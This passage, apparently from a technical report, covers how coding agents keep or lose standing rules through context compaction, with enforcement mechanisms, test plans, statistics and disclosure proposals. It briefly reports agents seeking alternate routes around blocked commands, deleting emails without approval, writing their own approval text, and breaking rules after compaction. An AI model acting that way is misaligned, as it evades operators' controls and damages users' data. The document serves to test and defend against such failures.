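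Blocking access to a resource can stop actions that checks on commands miss. Suppose the agent in the billing example runs a migration script that reads the production database's address from a settings file. A permission rule that blocks commands containing that address wouldn't catch the script, and neither would a hook that inspects only the command, because the address isn't in the command. A sandbox with no network route to the production database would stop the connection, as would leaving the production password out of the agent's environment. Blocking access is also safer because an agent may look for another route when a command fails, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in most attempts in OpenAI's barrier test.

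*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot arm. Its tools store the position of an obstacle outside the conversation, then plan and check the route before the arm moves. That check would still work if the rule about avoiding the obstacle were lost from the context.

Shen and colleagues measured how much a check of this kind helps beyond restating the rule. Their defense, STAR-Guard, uses a language model to extract each rule and record where it applies, which actions trigger it and what it requires. When the user resumes a task, the system adds the relevant rules to the request. A program then checks each proposed action. If a required step is missing, the program carries out that step and checks the action again, or blocks the action if it can't make it safe. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B.

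| Defense | Completed safely | Completed but broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| Restating the rule | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Checking actions | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Both | 81.2% | 1.9% |

Adding the check to the restated rule more than halved the remaining violations. Adding the restated rule to the check barely changed violations but helped the agent finish more tasks, probably because the agent proposed fewer actions that the program had to repair or block. With both, GPT-5.5 broke no rules and its safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B still broke the rule in 7.2% of runs. The check relies on the language model to extract the rule and match it to the task, so a mistake at either step can let a violation through.

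Over a long run, even a small gap in the check matters. Suppose a hook catches 95% of forbidden actions by an agent with the hypothetical 0.7% risk per occasion. The chance of at least one violation in 20 occasions falls from 13% to 0.7%, but after 400 occasions it is back to 13%. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that if the risk on each occasion never falls below some fixed amount above zero, a violation becomes almost certain as the occasions continue. A hook that recognizes most forbidden commands only delays this problem, which a sandbox avoids by making the action impossible.

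### Which rules a program can enforce

A program can enforce a rule if it can tell whether the rule forbids an action from the action itself and facts the harness already has.

| Rule | What the harness can control | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Don't write to this folder | Write access to the folder | Very little |
| Don't touch the production database | Network access and passwords | Copies of the data stored elsewhere |
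| Don't email anyone outside the company | Recipients' addresses | An internal list that forwards mail outside |
| Don't spend more than $100 | The amount of each purchase | Several smaller purchases, unless it keeps a running total |
| Don't delete email until I approve | Whether the user has approved this deletion | An approval that doesn't specify which emails |
| Pause for review between phases | Very little, since tool calls don't show where a phase ends | Most violations |
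| Ask before anything irreversible | A list of actions known to be dangerous | Irreversible actions that aren't on the list |

The harness could enforce the rule in the inbox experiment by holding every deletion until the user approves it, which would have prevented the deletions in all 43 sessions where they occurred. The approval has to come through a button or an authenticated message. If the harness looked for it in the conversation text, the statement that one agent wrote for itself might have counted as approval.

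"Ask before anything irreversible" is much harder because whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting a file is easy to undo if version control has a current copy, but may be impossible to undo if the file has unsaved changes. The delete tool in the inbox experiment only moved emails to the trash, so an agent with this broader rule could reasonably have concluded that it didn't need to ask.

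An operator can approximate the rule by requiring approval for whole classes of actions, such as deleting, sending, paying and deploying. This catches more violations but interrupts harmless work, and a user who sees dozens of requests may start approving them without reading. Making the actions reversible is often better. A harness can take a snapshot before each change, send deletions to a trash folder and hold outgoing emails for a few minutes. The agent then needs to ask only about actions the harness can't undo, such as payments.

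For rules that depend on judgment, a second model can review each risky action before it runs. The harness has to pin the rule in this reviewer's context too. The rule is easier for the reviewer to apply than for the agent because the reviewer can read just the rule, the proposed action and a few relevant facts, without 100,000 tokens of earlier work in between. Review reduces the risk of a violation, but the reviewer can still misjudge an action.

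Rules that a user gives during a session are the hardest to enforce in time. Permission settings and sandboxes usually exist before the session starts, but the developer may not mention the production database until an hour into the work. STAR-Guard uses a language model to turn such statements into restrictions. The model can miss rules, as it can with pinning, where CONPACT's extractor missed about one in eight rules about actions. The harness would be more reliable if it showed the user the proposed restriction, such as "block connections to this database", and applied it once the user confirmed.

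## A test plan for each mechanism

No published evaluation appears to test pinning, re-injection and trained self-compaction against the same rules in the same session. This section proposes a scenario and tests for doing so, and cites studies that have already run similar tests.

### One session with three rules

Suppose the developer from the billing example is using a coding agent with three rules, each from a different channel. The operator's system prompt forbids pushing code to the main branch. The nested file services/billing/CLAUDE.md allows database migrations only on the staging copy. An hour into the session, the developer sees the agent tidying up and writes, "Delete nothing until I confirm." Soon the context fills and the harness compacts it.

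The table shows what to expect for each rule if the harness relied on a single defense.

| Rule | Pinning | Re-injection | Trained self-compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pushes to main (system prompt) | Expected to survive | Expected to survive | Expected to survive |
| Migrations on staging only (nested file) | Exposed if the harness collects rules only from user messages | Exposed until the agent next touches a file in the folder | Unknown |
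| Delete nothing until I confirm (user message) | Expected to survive if the extractor records it, though CONPACT's missed about one action rule in eight | Exposed, since no file contains it | Unknown |

The system-prompt rule should survive in every column because most harnesses never summarize the system prompt. If it disappears, something is wrong with the harness. Two outcomes are unknown because nobody has published retention figures for a model using the compaction its developer trained it on. If OpenAI's endpoint still keeps user messages verbatim, the deletion rule would survive there, but the migration rule might not, because the agent would have read it in a tool result.

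Each rule also needs an occasion on which the agent has a reason to break it and a permitted way to finish:

- A fix for failed payments would reach customers sooner through the main branch, but the agent can open a pull request.
- The migration script targets production by default, but the agent can give it the staging address.
- Leftover files from the old library make a test fail, but the agent can ask the developer to confirm their deletion.

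The production database and the main branch should be stand-ins that accept the action and record it. The order of the three occasions should vary between runs. If the agent always deals with the leftover files first, it will reopen the billing folder and reload the nested rule before it gets to the migration, so the test will never cover the gap before the rule is reloaded.

A tester should also try compaction both in the middle of a chain of tool calls and just before a user message, because Codex appears to restore its initial context differently in the two cases. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* reports 2,520 probable compactions in 8,058 sessions with Claude and Codex, identified by sudden, lasting drops in context size. Of these, 79% happened in the middle of a chain of tool calls. In the inbox experiment, by contrast, a scripted user message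 followed every compaction.

### Tests for pinning

The simplest test is a program that compares the pinned text, character by character, with what the model receives after every compaction round. It has to check the assembled request, because a later trimming step can cut text that is still in the harness's buffer. If a model extracted the rule from a message, a person should also check the stored version once against the user's own words.

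A test for missed rules needs messages that are less explicit than CONPACT's. These would include short prohibitions, rules in the middle of long messages, and facts that imply a rule, such as "customers are using that database right now". The test would also include ordinary remarks that only sound like rules, so that the tester can report both how many rules the extractor missed and how many of its entries aren't rules.

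Testing revocation requires a longer script. Suppose that after the second compaction the developer writes, "Yes, delete the three old adapter files." The agent should delete those three without asking again but still ask before deleting a fourth. The tester then forces another compaction and rechecks both behaviors. A registry that only adds entries may restore the original ban without the approval, which is annoying but less dangerous than the agent treating the approval as the end of the ban. In a separate set of runs, the developer should lift the rule completely to check whether the next compaction restores it.

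Grading these runs requires a record of who approved what and when. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. A grader couldn't tell from such logs whether a deletion came before or after the confirmation.

The test with many rules should place the relevant rule among 15, 100 and 500 others, at different positions in the list. Chen tried 15 and saw no violations in 60 runs, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 5%. In one version, the rules should exceed the space set aside for them. The harness passes if it stops or warns the operator, and fails if it drops some rules and continues.

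Finally, every forbidden request should have a permitted counterpart, as in Chen's test of allowed actions. In the billing session, the agent should still push to a feature branch, migrate the staging copy and delete files after confirmation. Running these permitted requests without any rule shows whether an agent that fails is overcautious or can't do the task.

### Tests for re-injection

With re-injection, most of the risk comes from the state of the file when the harness reads it, so the proposed tests change the file, or the agent's relation to it, shortly before a compaction.

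| Set-up | What to check afterwards | What the designs suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A person rewords a rule in the root file | Which wording is in the context | The new one in Claude Code, probably the old one in Codex |
| The agent switches to a branch that lacks the file | Whether the harness warns anyone | Claude Code would load nothing from the missing file |
| The user forbids something that the file still allows | Whether the agent follows the user or the file | Unknown |
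| The agent rewrites the file while tidying documentation | Whether the altered text returns as a rule | Yes in Claude Code, probably not until the next run in Codex |
| The migration comes up before the agent reopens the billing folder | Whether the nested rule is in the context | Unclear in Claude Code |
| A file exceeds the length limit, with the rule at the start, middle or end | Whether the rule reaches the context | The end is most at risk |

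A program can grade most of this. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness log a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) of each rule file whenever it loads one. Comparing the hashes from before and after a compaction shows whether the file changed or went missing. For the nested rule, the log should also record how many actions the agent took before the rule returned, which would replace the hypothetical five-action gap with a measured one.

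The test in which the user overrules the file needs two versions, one where the summary restates the user's instruction and one where the summary omits it. If the agent follows the outdated file only when the instruction is missing, the omission caused the failure. If the agent follows the file in both versions, restoring the instruction won't help, and the user has to change the file.

These tests should first run without hooks or permission rules, because many safety rules in real use have no such controls to enforce them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of rule files in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

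### Tests for trained self-compaction

A model trained to compact its own context should be tested both on its developer's compaction path and in a third-party harness. Higher retention on the developer's path wouldn't by itself prove that the training worked, because the server may just be copying user messages. The test should therefore also deliver the same rule in a tool result, which that copying wouldn't preserve. If the rule survives in both channels, the model has probably learned to keep it, but if it survives only in user messages, the server's copying is the more likely cause.

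Tests should also vary the threshold at which compaction starts. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) trains a model to write its own checkpoints, and it uses a lower threshold in training than in evaluation so that the model gets enough practice. A model trained this way may have to summarize much larger contexts in use than the ones it learned on.

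Training probably covers rules that affect the score, such as a required output format. The test should concentrate on rules it is unlikely to cover:

- an arbitrary ban, such as "don't open anything in the folder called Dana"
- a rule with a condition that ends it, like the one about deletion
- a rule that makes the task harder and never helps with it
- a rule in a language other than the rest of the session

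Language is worth including because Chen also ran ConstraintRot in Chinese and Spanish, where compaction raised violations by 42 and 22 percentage points.

Ten rounds of compaction is a reasonable minimum for a test, because most sessions that compact do so fewer than ten times. In SyFI TraceLab, the 90th percentile among those sessions is 5 compactions for Claude and 7 for Codex. The 99th percentile is 12 for Claude but 37 for Codex, so an agent that will run unattended for days should be tested through about 40 rounds. Lowering the compaction threshold reaches these counts with fewer tokens, but it also shortens the history before each compaction, which makes an early rule easier to keep. Some runs should therefore use the default threshold.

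### Probing a summary that nobody can read

When the compacted state is encrypted, the tester has to infer retention from behavior. One way is to copy the session after each round, give the copy an occasion to break the rule, record what it does and throw it away. The original continues without having seen the question. If v₀ is the violation rate in sessions that never had the rule, v₁ the rate with the rule restated after compaction, and v the rate in the copies, then the share r of compacted states that still hold the rule follows from

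**v = r × v₁ + (1 − r) × v₀, so r = (v₀ − v) / (v₀ − v₁)**

With invented rates of 40% without the rule, 2% with it restated and 12% in the copies, r is 28/38, or about 74%. This uses the effective retention formula again, here to estimate how often the rule survived. The estimate assumes that a rule inside the encrypted state works as well as one restated in plain text, which may not be true. A low r could therefore also mean that the state holds the rule but the agent doesn't follow it.

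When a session is copied, the inference server can keep internal state from text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on open-weight models in which state left over from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Each copy should therefore start with a rebuilt cache, because otherwise the rule may still influence a control that is meant to run without it.

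### Removing one defense at a time

Real products combine these mechanisms. In the multi-agent system that *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes, the harness first clears old tool results, then summarizes older turns and pins the agent's mandate ahead of the summary. Agents can also look up earlier details in a trace of their own work. A count of zero violations in such a system doesn't show which part prevented them.

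The proposed remedy is to run the billing scenario with every defense on, then repeat it with one defense off at a time. For Claude Code with a rule registry added, that means one set of runs without the registry, one without the file reload, and one with a weak summarizer in place of the usual one. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the task, the tools and the point of compaction, as in the comparison by Ying and colleagues.

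Removing one defense at a time can hide its effect. If the registry and the summary both carry the deletion rule, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless. Only removing both would show that the agent needed one of them. Three defenses give eight combinations, so testing them all is feasible, at least with fewer runs for those that keep only one or two defenses.

In a small example, Zerhoudi and colleagues ran LLMLingua-2 on instruction files with and without a step that finds constraints by text pattern and puts them back.

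| Target length | Constraints kept by LLMLingua-2 alone | Constraints kept with re-insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 55% | 83% |
| A quarter | 18% | 65% |
| A tenth | 2% | 60% |

At a tenth of the original length, the added step accounted for nearly everything that survived. The 60% also shows how much an incomplete detector limits that step, which a pass rate for the whole system would have hidden.

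Hooks and permission checks need to be tested separately. If a hook blocks every deletion, you can tell whether the agent still follows the rule only by counting attempted deletions. If attempts rise sharply when the registry is turned off and completed deletions stay at zero, only the hook is protecting the files.

### How many runs are enough

A clean result from a small test is weak evidence. If none of n independent runs contains a violation, the highest true rate p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, comes from

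**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

For more than about 20 runs, p is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a violation | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

In Chen's main test, GLM-5.1 had no violations in its 27 runs after compaction, but its true violation rate could still be as high as about 10%. With pinning, the seven models had no violations in 189 runs (27 per model), which puts an upper limit of 1.6% on their average violation rate, though one weak model could be well above that.

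Showing that the violation rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a violation for each combination of rule, model and harness. One violation raises the requirement to 473 runs, and two raise it to 628. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping after a convenient stretch without violations makes any defense look better. Even a good defense with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a violation, and one with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

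The number of runs needed to compare defenses depends on how much their loss rates differ. A little over 20 runs per condition are enough to show that a defense cuts the loss of rules from 37% (the SWE-chat rate for scope exclusions) to 5%, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a 5% loss from a 2% loss takes nearly 600 runs per condition. Many published comparisons are large enough to detect the first difference but far too small to detect the second.

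All of this assumes independent runs, but the inbox experiment's 100 sessions weren't independent because they came from only 20 summaries. If 300 clean runs came from only 60 summaries, a cautious tester would count 60, which gives a limit of about 5%. Testing all three rules in each session, as in the billing scenario, is a better way to reduce the number of sessions than reusing summaries, as long as the tester checks that breaking one rule doesn't make the agent more likely to break the next.

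Long contexts also make runs expensive. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on their 220,000-token experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, even though it is a small model and only had to write summaries. They wanted to use histories of 320,000 tokens, about 80% of the model's context window, but OpenAI's API kept returning errors at that length. It makes sense to measure retention on a large sample, since that needs only a summary and a judge, and to save full agent runs for rules that fail this test or whose violation would cause serious harm.

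### What evaluators do now

The tools for much of this already exist. As of May 2026, UK AISI's documentation for Inspect lists five compaction settings:

- **Native** uses the model provider's own compaction, where Inspect supports it (some OpenAI models and Claude 4.6).
- **Summary** has a model write a summary.
- **Edit** clears old reasoning and tool results.
- **Trim** drops older messages.
- **Auto**, the recommended default, tries native compaction and falls back on a summary.

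The tester can also set the compaction threshold and, for summaries, choose the summarizer and its prompt. Inspect keeps the full message history after compaction, so a grader can compare what the model received with what the harness removed.

Some of Inspect's defaults could spoil a test of standing rules. The summary and trim settings preserve the system message and the original task messages, so a rule in the task prompt is pinned automatically and will score perfectly. ProgramBench's three anti-cheating rules, for example, would never leave the context. To test the summary itself, the tester has to deliver the rule in a later message or a tool result. If the agent has a memory tool, the summary setting also warns the model to save important information before compaction, which adds a second defense unless the tester turns it off. With the auto setting, one model may use native compaction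 and another an ordinary summary, so a difference in their results may come from the compaction method rather than the models.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, UK AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. For the main experiment, they report using Inspect's default summary method and compacting at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. They recommend that evaluators document such choices as part of the test design. Their benchmarks measure capability, though, and don't test whether rules survive compaction.

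METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, moved its evaluations to Inspect, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher ran Claude Code and Codex inside Inspect and found no clear advantage over METR's own harnesses. The proposed tests of file reloading are therefore practical, since a tester can run the real product in Inspect without rebuilding it. The note gives the token budgets, 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, but not how or when either product compacted its context.

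OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that testers used compaction differently on the same model. OpenAI limited its own cybersecurity tests to ten context windows, which allowed at most nine compactions. Apollo Research used compaction only to rerun its longer tasks. Irregular, an outside security company, didn't make full use of compaction because it had too little time to experiment with it. METR had access to a harness with compaction but found no significant improvement over its main one. The card doesn't give the threshold at which any of them compacted, or the number of compactions in a typical run.

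Salle and colleagues come closest to fully disclosing their test setup. They name the harness, describe each compaction method, and publish the thresholds, the summary prompt and the average number of compactions per run. Anyone could repeat their test with a different model, or see why the result might not carry over to a different harness.

### What an evaluation should disclose

The following list is a proposal, drawn from the settings that changed results in the studies so far:

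- the harness and its version, and whether compaction ran in the harness or on the provider's server
- the compaction method, including any fallback, and the threshold in tokens and as a share of the window
- the summarizer, its reasoning effort and its full prompt
- everything that escapes summarization, such as system messages, the first user message, recent turns, reloaded files and saved notes
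- the exact wording of each rule, its channel, and its distance from the first compaction
- the number of compactions per run, and how many happened in the middle of a task
- retention and violations for each rule and round, with attempted and completed violations counted separately
- permitted actions that the agent refused
- the number of runs and of independent summaries, with confidence intervals
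- how the graders worked and how often they agreed with people

Most of this could come from the harness's log. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record, for each compaction, which pinned constraints the summary kept or dropped, along with a pointer to the full transcript and its hash. An outsider could then check a claimed retention rate without rerunning the experiment.

Some products don't yet pass this information on. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects coding agents to editors, can report how full the context is but has had no way to report that the agent is compacting it. *Session compaction*, a proposal by the contributor benbrandt, would add messages for the start and end of each compaction and let the agent share the summary it kept. Sharing would be optional, so a tester could count compactions in any product that adopted the change but might still need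 behavioral probes to find out what survived.
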